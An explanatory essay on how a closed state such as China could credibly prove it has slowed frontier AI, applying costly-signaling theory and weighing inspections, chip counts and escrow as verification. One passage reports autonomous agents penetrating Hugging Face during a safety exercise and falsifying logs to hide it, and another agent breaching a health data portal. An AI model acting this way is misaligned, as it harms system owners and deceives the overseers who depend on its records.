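# Costly signals a closed state could send to prove it has slowed frontier AI

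## What a closed state would have to prove

Suppose a government without a free press, independent courts or open opposition announces that its laboratories have stopped training AI models that require more than a stated amount of computation, say 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A foreign government with its own AI program must decide whether to believe this and slow down too. If it ignores a true announcement, both countries keep running risks that one of them had offered to reduce. If it acts on a false one, the country that lied pulls ahead. Officials take that second outcome seriously. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned in September 2026 that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, according to *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026).

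Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the research that produces their successors. A slowdown is a deliberate limit on training or research that would otherwise advance frontier AI. A state is closed if its press, courts, legislature and employees cannot freely expose a broken government promise. Its rival is the foreign government that has to judge whether an announced slowdown is real. Four measures might make the announcement believable: admitting foreign inspectors, shutting down or moving chips, accepting monitoring hardware, and reporting computing capacity under outside checks. Each could be what theorists call a costly signal, an act that would require a state with other intentions to give up more than it was willing to. Most of the literature concerns China, but any closed state would have the same difficulty being believed.

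### What a slowdown would limit

Frontier models run on AI chips, processors that carry out enormous numbers of multiplications in parallel. Companies install them by the tens of thousands in data centers, which supply power, cooling and fast links between the chips. Analysts measure this capacity, called compute, in chips, in operations per second, or in the total operations a job takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Because chips differ in performance, analysts often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 design) that would give the same total performance.

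Training sets a model's internal numbers, called parameters, by running the model over large amounts of text and other data. Inference is using the trained model to produce answers. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of one. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10²⁶ FLOP. Inference takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token.

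An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training, and a large run might achieve 40 percent of that. At this rate, 10²⁶ FLOP takes 2.9 million chip-days, which is a month on 100,000 chips or nearly ten months on 10,000. If each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power, the one-month run needs about 140 megawatts, the output of a small power station. The ten-month run needs 14 megawatts, so its site would look like an ordinary commercial data center.

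Slowing down could mean capping training compute, but it could also mean halting data center construction. A construction halt is the easiest limit to check from outside, since building sites, substations and cooling equipment show up in satellite images. But it leaves every existing chip available for training.

A training cap restricts how people use the chips. The buildings and power draw stay the same, and the same machines may also answer customers' questions, so a data center that violates the cap can look like one that complies when seen from outside. The cap also blocks only one way to get a better model. In a spring 2026 memo, the White House science office accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models, which means training on their outputs to copy much of their performance cheaply. The office did not accuse Beijing of endorsing the campaigns,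 the Los Angeles Times reported.

Bans on certain kinds of post-training are even harder to check. In post-training, developers take a model that has already learned from bulk data and improve it further, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Much of the computing can go into generating the attempts. This is inference, which is also how a model serves customers, so even someone reading the power meter could mistake the training for heavy customer use.

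Limits on automated AI research, in which AI systems write the code and run the experiments for their successors, leave the least visible evidence. The work consists of ordinary inference and many small experiments. A permitted coding assistant differs from a forbidden automated researcher in the task it is given, which satellites cannot see. A halt to construction is the easiest limit to demonstrate but has the least effect in the short run, while some of the limits that would take effect immediately are nearly invisible.

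### Known sites and unknown ones

Suppose the announcing state gives its rival a list of data centers, chips and workloads. Everything on the list is declared compute, and anything left off is undeclared. The rival needs to be sure that the listed facilities obey the limit and that no unlisted facility breaks it.

A closed state would have to prove that it is obeying the limits at its declared sites and that it has no undeclared ones. Checking the declared sites requires someone to see the chips, the records of what they ran, or the traffic between them, which the state can allow. But even if it opened every declared site, it could still train a forbidden model elsewhere in the country or on computers rented abroad. Evidence that it hasn't must come largely from outside the declared sites, for instance from comparing the number of chips the country has made, bought or smuggled with the number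 it declared.

Such counts were unreliable in late 2026. Congressional committees and federal prosecutors were looking into Nvidia's part in sending advanced chips to China, according to CBS News' *Transcript* (2026) of an interview with Bessent. Bessent spoke only of the possibility of illicit sales, and he argued that deals of that size always leave shipping papers and payments behind. Those traces could help a rival reconstruct a total, but only after the chips have moved. Export records also omit the chips that China makes for itself and those that Chinese entities rent in overseas data centers. The US Commerce Department moved to restrict such rentals on November 16, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

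Some people already suspect China of running a hidden program, before any announcement of a slowdown. China says its strategy is to apply AI across industry and that it is less interested in artificial general intelligence (AGI), a model able to do any intellectual task a person can. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment, told the Los Angeles Times that people in the American AI world find this hard to believe and wonder about "an AGI program hidden in the mountains somewhere". The newspaper added that most insiders think Beijing's guidance to its companies fairly reflects its intentions. Whether a hidden program could grow large enough to matter before a rival found it is a separate question.

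Slow progress alone would not prove that a state had chosen to slow down. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under President Biden, told the same newspaper that China's lag is not a deliberate strategy, and that the heads of its top laboratories openly complain of having too little compute. A state short of compute could announce a cap it had no means of exceeding, and its rival would see full compliance without learning whether the state was holding back. The cap therefore has to be lower than what the state could otherwise reach.

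### How broken promises come out

In an open state, many people can contradict the government at tolerable risk to themselves. Journalists publish what officials want kept quiet. Courts compel agencies and companies to hand over documents. Legislators summon witnesses, and those in opposition have a motive to do so. Employees who report wrongdoing have some legal protection against dismissal. Evidence that an AI agreement has been breached can emerge even when nobody is looking for it, for example through a shareholder lawsuit or a planning dispute over a substation.

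In the Nvidia inquiries, for example, committees and prosecutors pursued the company even while the president was saying publicly that its former chief executive should get his job back. Failures of AI systems become public in similar ways. VOA recounts a Reuters report that nearly 700 autonomous agents built on OpenAI models penetrated the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it. Australia later disclosed that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

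Any newspapers, courts or legislature in a closed state answer to the government whose promise is in question. Its regulators can still be strict with companies. Poe Zhao, an analyst who founded the publication Hello China Tech, told The Indian Express that Chinese regulators may inspect training data and algorithms. But the duties behind those inspections apply to companies that offer a generative AI service to the public in mainland China, and current rules give no independent outsider a continuing role inside a laboratory while it develops a model. That would make the rules weakest for a model that a laboratory trains but never releases, which is the kind a rival would worry about.

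American regulation does not require such an outsider either, though Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed placing independent evaluators inside laboratories with access to training as it happens. Unlike an evaluator in a closed state, one in the United States who saw a breach could go to a newspaper, a court or a senator.

Even in an open state, a secret program may not be exposed quickly. The United States built the atomic bomb with a workforce of more than 100,000 while the public and most of Congress knew nothing of it. The National Security Agency began collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk in 2001, but documents confirming the program reached the public only in 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden gave them to journalists. A federal appeals court found the program unlawful in 2015, and Congress ended it that year. The press, a court and Congress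 did check the program, but more than a decade after it began, and Snowden faced criminal charges for the leak.

Some American work on frontier AI is also secret. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a June 2026 executive order that creates classified tests of frontier models' cyber abilities. It also reports that the Energy Department's nuclear security agency and the national laboratories have assessed Anthropic's models for nuclear risk, in a Top Secret setting, since April 2024. But an open state still offers its rivals a fair chance that somebody will expose a large breach without their help, though perhaps late. That chance is much smaller in a closed state, which therefore has to supply a substitute.

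Even a sincere closed government might struggle to vouch for its own companies. Asia Society finds that neither Washington nor Beijing has a body with both the skill to evaluate frontier models and the authority to act on the results. Leaders who ordered a slowdown might not know whether their laboratories had carried it out.

### Diplomacy as of late November 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. People who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side treated runaway AI as an academic worry and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said Beijing tends to see any American initiative to limit a capability as "a trap". That November, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi nevertheless affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

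President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 led to a new dialogue. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that when Xi came to Washington in September, the two presidents agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and said it would meet by November.

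Much about the channel was still undecided two months later. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on November 17 that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

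Bessent set out American expectations on November 10 in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), based on the text the Treasury released, lists three: an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release, an exchange on keeping human judgment in command of the technology, and the direct line for incidents. He also said the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). None of these measures limits training or provides a way to check a limit. A state chooses what to report over an incident line, and one that had broken its own cap would have no reason to use it.

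The presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a Chinese state-media account. Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting the same day that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reported. The next day in Washington, he said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would contain or when negotiations would start. Bessent told CNBC that the two sides had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve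 AI. Public accounts do not make clear whether the dialogue itself met in November. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

Chinese officials have talked about losing control of AI. In July 2026 Xi told a conference in Shanghai that countries must refine measures "to forestall loss of control", and called for technological monitoring and early warning. China's ambassador to the United Nations said in 2023 that humanity must keep the ability to "press the stop button". Both statements appear in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that campaigns for an international halt to the most advanced AI work. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, non-binding guidance from a national standards committee, names models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or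 break out of test environments.

Beijing has said far less about slowing down. Amodei's September case for pacing frontier development came with proposals to block chip sales to China and preserve the American lead. On September 14, when Reuters asked about the calls for a slowdown, a Foreign Ministry spokesman replied that spreading threat narratives and engaging in vicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance. Zhao, in The Indian Express, reads this as a response to how the calls were framed rather than a position on any particular pacing mechanism.

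No closed state appears to have announced a slowdown of frontier AI as of late November 2026. For China, MIRI's memo is fairly good evidence of this up to July, because MIRI was looking for encouraging official statements and the memo contains no such announcement, but it does not cover other closed states. The government that declares a cap of 10²⁶ operations is therefore still hypothetical, and predictions of how a rival would respond have to rely on theory and on the record of agreements about other technologies.

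## When a costly act convinces a rival

A government that means to keep its cap of 10²⁶ operations can issue the same announcement as one that means to break it in secret. Game theorists call this cheap talk, a statement that costs the same whether it is true or false, and a rival learns little from it.

Political scientists developed the theory of costly signals mainly to explain threats of war. A state that would not fight has reason to pretend that it would, so its opponent needs a way to tell a serious threat from a bluff. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguished two kinds of signal that leaders can send. They can tie their hands by ensuring that they will suffer later if they don't follow through, for example by making the threat so publicly that a retreat would disgrace them at home. Or they can sink costs by spending money upfront that they can't recover whether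 or not they follow through. In Fearon's models, leaders never bluffed with either signal. They did better on average by tying their hands, although this also made war more likely.

### Four kinds of cost

Fearon's two signals differ in when the state bears the cost and in whether that cost depends on what it does afterwards. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that these two properties allow four combinations. Fearon left out installment costs, which fall in the future whatever the state does, and reducible costs, which the state bears now but can recover by doing what it said it would. Quek's example of an installment cost is the upkeep of a nuclear base on an ally's soil. Bomb shelters are a reducible cost. A government that builds them has spent the money, but it will lose fewer people if it goes to war, which makes its threat to fight easier to believe.

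CSET, a research center on security and technology at Georgetown University, applied the four kinds of costly signal to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). Its examples include public commitments to test models (tied hands) and tools that track the use of AI chips in data centers (an installment cost). A state announcing a slowdown could use all four.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Does its later conduct change the bill? | Example in a slowdown |
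|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks the promise | It agrees in advance to lose access to imported chips if it exceeds the cap |
| Sunk | Now | No | It abandons a half-built data center |
| Installment | Later | No | It pays for years of chip accounting at its data centers |
| Reducible | Now | Yes, it recovers the cost by keeping the promise | It deposits money with a third country, which returns it when the cap expires |

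A state can stop incurring installment costs unless it is locked into them, a weakness Quek discusses. A government that promised ten years of chip accounting could end it in the third year, so a rival should count only the costs it expects the government to bear, unless a further penalty commits the government to the rest.

Most real signals combine several kinds of signal. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, observed that mobilizing troops always costs money and also raises the chance of winning, which makes fighting more attractive. When he included both effects in one model, bluffing became possible again, so Fearon's result about bluffs depends on modeling the two effects separately. Scrapping AI chips would also be a mixed signal, because the state would lose the money it spent on them and have fewer chips left to break its cap.

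The strength of a signal also depends on who bears its cost. CSET notes that companies may think about these costs differently from governments. If a government orders a private laboratory to give up a data center, the company's shareholders may bear most of the loss, while the officials who would decide on a secret program hardly feel it. A rival that judges the signal by the market value of the lost equipment will then overestimate its strength.

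Quek tested the four kinds on 1,707 American adults, who read that "Country X" had threatened "Country Z" with war over territory and rated from 0 to 6 how likely it was to carry out the threat. Increasing the cost of the signal from zero to the maximum raised the average rating from 3.42 to 4.27 for sunk costs and from 4.45 to 4.91 for tied hands. For installment costs, the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only reducible costs helped even when they were low, with ratings rising from 3.11 at no cost to 4.04 at low cost and 4.95 at high cost. These results support deposits and similar schemes only mildly, because the respondents were members of the public judging a threat, and a promise to stop training AI models gives a liar different incentives.

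### Why an equal price cannot separate the honest from the cheats

A state that would really fight usually cares more about the prize than a bluffer does, so it will give up more to make its threat believed. But a state that only pretends to slow its AI development has more to gain from being believed than an honest state does. If the rival believes the announcement and slows down, the cheat gets the same benefits an honest state would and can also race ahead in secret.

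Let B be the benefit of being believed and G the extra gain a cheat gets from racing in secret. An honest state will accept a loss of up to B to send a convincing signal, while a cheat will accept a loss of up to B + G. If B is 10 and G is 15, in whatever units the two governments care about, the honest state's limit is 10 and the cheat's is 25.

If the signal costs 8, both the honest state and the cheat send it, and the rival learns nothing. If it costs 20, only the cheat sends it, so a rival that understood the situation would take the signal as a sign of bad faith. Above 25, neither sends it. If the signal costs both states the same, there is therefore no cost at which only the honest state would send it.

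A separating signal is one that an honest state would send and a cheating state would not. It must cost the honest state at most B (here, 10) and the cheating state more than B + G (here, 25). The cheating state's cost must therefore exceed the honest state's by more than G, and raising both costs by the same amount does not widen the gap.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, prove a result of the same form. Their paper is about how the United States could convince adversaries that it would not threaten their survival if powerful AI gave it an overwhelming advantage. They explicitly leave aside promises not to develop such AI, so their result applies to a closed state's slowdown only by analogy.

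In the game, a state knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but its adversary does not. The state sends a signal, and the adversary then decides whether to start a preventive war. If the adversary does not attack, the state acquires its advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. Here B is the cost of the war avoided, and G is what an aggressive state gains from domination. A restrained state will sink up to B, while an aggressive one will sink up to B + G, so any sunk cost large enough to deter the aggressive state also deters the restrained one. For the same reason, installment costs cannot separate the two types.

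An equal price can still work if the honest state values being believed more than the cheat does, by a margin larger than G. If being believed is worth 30 to the honest state and 10 to the cheat, whose limit is still 25, only the honest state would pay a price of 27. The honest state might value being believed more because it seriously fears losing control of AI and its rival's slowdown would reduce that danger, whereas a cheat that thinks the danger imaginary would want the slowdown only for the lead. But the rival would have to know both limits to draw the right conclusion from a price of 27, and a government's private fear of AI is about as hard to observe as its honesty.

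Quek traces costly signaling to an older theory by the economist Michael Spence, in which a signal's cost varies with the quality of what is on offer. In Spence's well-known example, a degree can persuade employers because able workers find it easier to earn. An announcing state likewise needs a signal that is easy to send if it obeys its cap but hard to send if it does not.

### Making the cheat pay

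Verification can produce such a signal. Both kinds of state bear the expense of being checked and lose some secrets, but only the cheat risks being caught. Suppose that checking lowers each state's payoff by 4. A cheat that escapes detection gets the full 25. One that is caught in time loses both B and G, because the rival starts racing again before the secret work has paid off, and incurs a further penalty of 20, perhaps in lost trade.

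If d is the probability of being caught in time, the cheat can expect 25(1 − d) − 20d − 4, or 21 − 45d. It would get 10 − 4 = 6 by keeping its promise. Cheating is therefore worse once d exceeds one third, or 60 percent without the extra penalty. The checks can be imperfect, but they have to work early, because a cheat loses much less if it is caught after taking a decisive lead.

A state with bad intentions might respond to such odds by sending the signal and then obeying the cap, since 6 is better than nothing. The rival would get the slowdown without learning what kind of government it was dealing with. Patell and Guest find the same pattern with tied hands and with reducible costs. Both types of state send the signal and behave, provided that the penalty is at least as large as the gain from exploiting the advantage. The signal separates the types only when the penalty is very large and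 an aggressive state would rather fight early than leave its advantage unused. This is good news for an AI slowdown, because the rival does not need to know the announcing state's intentions if it can make cheating worse for that state than complying.

One device they discuss is escrow, in which an independent third party holds something valuable until the state has kept its promise. They suggest using AI chips housed in a country over which the state has little control. The state could still use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them after a violation. An honest state would therefore lose little, while a state that cheated would risk its whole deposit.

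Patell and Guest also describe foreclosure, an act that makes it impossible or very difficult for the state to break its promise. Foreclosure reduces G itself, whereas penalties are meant to outweigh it. If G fell to zero, a dishonest government would have nothing to gain by cheating, and the rival could stop worrying about its intentions. Partial foreclosure also helps. If the state gave up enough capacity to cut G from 15 to 5, the required chance of detection in the example would fall from one third to one seventh.

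Complete foreclosure is hard to demonstrate because the rival also has to rule out systems it doesn't know about. This is true of Patell and Guest's American case as well as a closed state's. If a state destroys every chip it has declared but keeps a secret stock elsewhere, it has paid a large sunk cost without foreclosing anything that matters. A state can also rebuild what it destroyed, so the destruction protects the rival only for as long as rebuilding would take.

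### Would anyone at home punish the leader?

A penalty could also come from the state's own people. Fearon (1994) called this an audience cost in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*. In his model, a leader who backs down in an international crisis is punished politically at home, and the punishment grows as the public confrontation goes on. He argued that democratic leaders face larger audience costs, which makes their threats easier to believe. If so, a closed state would start at a disadvantage in convincing a rival.

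*Autocratic Audience Costs* (Weeks 2008) disputed this. Weeks argued that leaders face audience costs if domestic groups are able and willing to coordinate against them, if those groups dislike seeing the leader back down, and if foreigners can see that the leader is at risk. These groups need not be voters, since senior party officials or generals can also remove a leader. When she separated authoritarian governments by type, democracies were no better than most of them at signaling resolve. The exceptions included personalist regimes, in which the leader can keep the elite from organizing, and unstable governments whose leaders' vulnerability outsiders cannot observe. It therefore matters for China whether the senior party elite could still act together against Xi Jinping, who had the limit on presidential terms abolished in 2018, but outsiders find that hard to judge.

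The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss argued in 2013 that Beijing signals resolve by allowing or suppressing nationalist protests. Once protests begin, the government finds it harder to back down because the protesters may turn on it. Quek counts her work, along with survey experiments in China by Quek and Johnston (2018) and by Weiss and Dafoe (2019), as evidence that audience costs also matter in authoritarian states.

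Other scholars doubt that audience costs matter much anywhere. Quek quotes the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who studied a dozen great-power crises and found little evidence that audience costs were crucial in any of them. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* (2018) reports that audience costs depend heavily on a free press as well as on the type of regime. This suggests that a closed state would have more trouble generating them, even if Weeks is right about elites.

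Even if Weeks and Weiss are right about China, Chinese citizens probably would not punish a leader for secretly continuing AI work after promising to stop. Citizens can see a leader back down in a crisis, but they would have to learn of a secret training run from a press the state controls. Those who did learn of it might also approve, because the leader would have deceived a foreign rival to make the country stronger, rather than losing face in a territorial dispute. Patell and Guest similarly find it unclear whether American voters would punish their leaders for breaking a promise to an adversary if the breach seemed to benefit the United States.

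Senior officials are more likely to punish a violation, because they would know more. But they too would probably object to the consequences of getting caught, such as sanctions or a renewed race, rather than to the lie itself. Their anger would then depend on whether a foreign government could detect the violation and was willing to respond.

Nationalist opinion could even penalize an honest slowdown more than a fake one, the reverse of what a separating signal requires. The mechanism Weiss describes penalizes Beijing for looking weak, and a slowdown under foreign pressure might look weak. An honest leader would have to bear that criticism, while a cheating leader could escape some of it by quietly telling the generals and party elders that the work was continuing. Domestic opinion therefore seems a poor source of credibility for a slowdown, and most of the penalty for cheating would have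 to come from abroad.

### When the prize or the leaders change

The penalties in these examples are fixed, but the gain from cheating may grow. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. A state that obtains much more powerful AI may become so rich or strong that the money it left on deposit no longer matters, and so secure that it no longer cares what other governments think. Its present behavior is therefore a poor guide to what it would do then.

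In the earlier example, if the chance of being caught in time is 50 percent, G is 15 and the penalty is 20, cheating has an expected return of 2.5 and honesty returns 10, before subtracting the 4 that either course costs. If researchers come to expect a breakthrough and G rises to 60, the expected return from cheating rises to 25. The penalty would then have to exceed 50 to deter cheating, but the two governments may have set it at 20 when they signed the agreement years earlier.

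The penalty could grow over time. Patell and Guest suggest escrow payments that rise with the economy, or deposits of things that powerful AI would not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artifacts. They also warn that a state with overwhelming power might take its deposit back by force.

A slowdown has one advantage over commitments meant to restrain a state that already has the decisive technology, because a cap on training applies earlier. If the rival discovers a breach while the secret program is still small, the cheating state is not yet powerful enough to disregard the penalties. This is a reason to put effort into early detection, since no government is likely to agree in advance to a penalty large enough to deter a state on the brink of dominance.

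The other difficulty, the type-shift problem, is that an honest state may not stay honest. Standard signaling models treat a state's honesty as fixed, but leaders die, lose power or change their minds, and they may do so just as the prize comes within reach. A government may be sincere when it scraps a data center, and its successor may regret the decision.

Patell and Guest work out how much of this risk a rival can tolerate. Let p be the probability that a restrained state later turns aggressive, V the rival's loss if that happens, and c the cost of acting now instead of trusting. The rival should trust the state only if pV ≤ c, so p can be at most c/V. In their model, c is the cost of a preventive war. For a slowdown, it would be the cost of continuing to race against a state that had sincerely stopped. If c is 10 and V is 100, the rival can accept a risk of up to 10 percent. If it saw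 a 5 percent chance that the announcing state was already lying, and a 6 percent chance that an honest one would later change course, the combined risk would be nearly 11 percent, just over the limit.

Patell and Guest stress that modest reassurance can be enough when a rival is unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible at all. But money spent when a slowdown is announced is evidence about the leaders who spent it, not their successors, and the risk that a successor will break the promise is harder to estimate in a closed state. Outsiders see little of how leaders are chosen or what their likely successors think of AI, and no independent court or legislature could hold a new leader to the old one's promise.

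Installment costs are of some use here, even though they cannot separate honest states from cheats. If a state has to renew its payments or readmit the accountants every year, its rival gets regular chances to notice a change of policy. A new leader who openly abandoned the slowdown would stop paying, but one who preferred to cheat would keep paying, and the rival would have to rely on the checks to catch the cheating.

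## Letting foreign inspectors into data centers and laboratories

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, a commentary AI Frontiers published in August 2026, describes a scheme called whole-lab inspection. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside frontier AI companies in each other's countries. They could walk through offices and data centers, question employees, and read the companies' messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. Their computer access would be read-only.

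The commentary responds to people who think a slowdown must wait for hardware that can prove what a chip ran without revealing secrets. A determined state might fool such hardware, for instance by extracting its cryptographic keys. Inspectors who can see the work itself need that proof less. Most of the records they would want already exist, because AI companies log their experiments to track computing time. According to the commentary, most of these companies also record employees' screens and keystrokes.

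This breadth is the best argument for the proposal. To hide a large training run, a company would have to falsify the job records, keep the code out of the shared repository, keep the team off the company chat, explain what the missing chips were doing, and keep all these accounts consistent. Inspectors could also look for violations that leave almost no trace outside the building. To check limits on automated AI research, they could start with the jobs that use the most compute and ask what each one is for. To check limits on post-training, they could see whether the problems a model is practicing on fall within the permitted subjects.

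Inspections could mostly rely on existing technology. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances, although some would take major investment in equipment and a few years of work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but it also cites a four-level scheme for AI audits. The top level, designed to catch active deception, combines short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample chips and continuous monitoring. A rival that fears a secret program would want that level, but the scheme's designers judged it not yet feasible, technically or organizationally.

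### An inspection, step by step

Inspectors first need a list of the state's declared AI chips to check. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require governments to register every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100 chips and update the register every 90 days. The register would give each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and the links between them.

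The inspectors can then check a random sample of the listed chips instead of counting all 20,000. If 1 percent of the chips have been moved elsewhere, a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only 20 chips are missing, the chance falls to 26 percent, but 20 chips would take centuries to perform 10²⁶ operations.

Sampling from the list of declared chips does not reveal undeclared ones. To find those, inspectors have to search the rooms and compare the site's electricity use with what the declared chips should draw. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 20,000 declared chips need 28 megawatts, and 1,000 undeclared chips would add 5 percent. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends this comparison but warns that it is difficult at sites that mix old chips with new ones, or AI chips with ordinary processors.

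Inspectors can use serial numbers to check whether the chips they see in June are the ones they counted in March, and whether they have been shown the same chips at two sites. But a skilled workshop could forge a printed number, and even a genuine number doesn't show what the chip has computed.

Seals show whether anyone has opened a door or a cabinet. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material does not go into weapons, uses numbered seals. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes them as a precedent for inspecting AI hardware. Seals would work well on a storeroom of switched-off chips, but technicians need access to a working data center. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and engineers traced most of them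 to the chips. At a site like that, inspectors might have to replace seals every day.

Cameras can cover the rooms that have to stay open. They show whether anyone removes a chip, adds one or rewires the machines, but not what the chips are computing.

Inspectors at the gates can catch chips going in or out. The draft treaty would require 14 days' notice before any chips moved and would let inspectors watch the move. A finished model is much easier to smuggle. A model with a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, so someone could carry it out on a drive the size of a matchbox or send it over the site's internet connection.

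So far the inspectors know roughly how many chips the site has and whether they stay there. To find out whether anyone is breaking the cap, they need access to the logs, code and staff. Under the draft treaty, the developer would have to submit its code and data before any training run above 10²² operations, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The treaty would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations.

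The inspected company writes the logs, so it could falsify them. Wasil and colleagues list doctored logs among the ways to defeat an inspection, along with hidden hardware and moving the work to an organization that has not registered as an AI developer. They think data center inspectors would probably need chips that record their own activity to detect forbidden training, which conflicts with the claim that low-tech methods are enough. Inspecting the whole lab partly addresses the problem of false logs, because they would also have to match the code, the messages and the employees' accounts. The volume of records is another difficulty. AI Frontiers suggests that inspectors could use AI agents, perhaps the company's own, to search the records, but a dishonest company could train its agents to overlook the evidence.

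Interviews can reveal what the records omit, such as a group of engineers who left for an undisclosed project. But they work best when employees can speak freely, which a closed state does not allow. Hans Blix, who led the UN inspections in Iraq, reported in January 2003 that the people his team had asked to interview in Baghdad would talk only with an Iraqi official present or at the government office that handled inspections. Supervised interviews can still expose contradictions between accounts, but inspectors learn very little if everyone denies a breach.

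### Resident, scheduled and short-notice inspections

Resident inspectors see the most. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) recount in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Inspectors living at a declared data center would be present throughout a training run.

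Qualified inspectors would be hard to hire. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Anyone good enough to recognize a disguised training run could get a far better-paid job at one of the companies under inspection or at a foreign competitor.

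Scheduled visits need fewer people, but the site knows when inspectors are coming. Advance notice is acceptable for nuclear inspections because they mainly check an inventory. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes how states declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is, and inspectors regularly measure it to verify the accounts. Missing uranium is still missing when the inspector arrives, but a company could pause a forbidden training run for the week of the visit, and the chips would look the same as they did before the run. Scheduled visits are therefore much better for counting chips than for checking limits on training.

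Short-notice visits, also called challenge inspections, are for sites that a rival suspects. If Anyone Builds It's *Article X*, part of another draft treaty, would require a government to open such a site within 24 hours. Until then, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. These visits are much more likely to find hidden chips than hidden work. A day is plenty of time to stop a job and wipe the records, but removing 10,000 H100s would mean moving more than 160 tonnes of equipment, since each eight-chip server weighs about 130 kilograms.

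Inspections also depend on somebody knowing where to look. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Governments then have to be willing to make an accusation. *Article X* requires a majority of the treaty's executive council to approve each inspection and allows at most 20 a year in any country. The Chemical Weapons Convention has given its members a right to short-notice inspections since 1997, but none used it in the first 25 years. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that states tend not to invoke such rights when a great power backs the suspect. They propose that unusual patterns in computing activity should trigger visits automatically. States would probably be most reluctant to accuse China, which is itself a great power.

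### How China has treated foreign inspectors

China has admitted nuclear inspectors for decades, on terms it largely sets itself. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes it as a nuclear-weapon state, so it doesn't have to accept IAEA inspections, but it offered some voluntarily in an agreement that took effect in 1989. China lists civilian facilities, and the agency chooses which to inspect. The agency has chosen only a few, including an enrichment plant that uses Russian centrifuges. Because China openly makes nuclear weapons, the inspectors have never had to rule out a hidden program.

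In 2002 China became the first of the five recognized nuclear powers to bring into force an additional protocol, which gives the International Atomic Energy Agency more information. But China stopped publishing annual figures for its civilian plutonium stock after reporting the figure for the end of 2016, while it was developing reactors and reprocessing plants that could enlarge the stock. A rival would notice that China withdrew this voluntary disclosure just as the figures were becoming more informative.

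The Chemical Weapons Convention makes inspections compulsory and holds every member to the same rules. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention, has carried out several hundred inspections in China. Some concern munitions that Japanese forces abandoned there in 1945. The convention requires Japan to destroy them, so China gains from having inspectors check the work.

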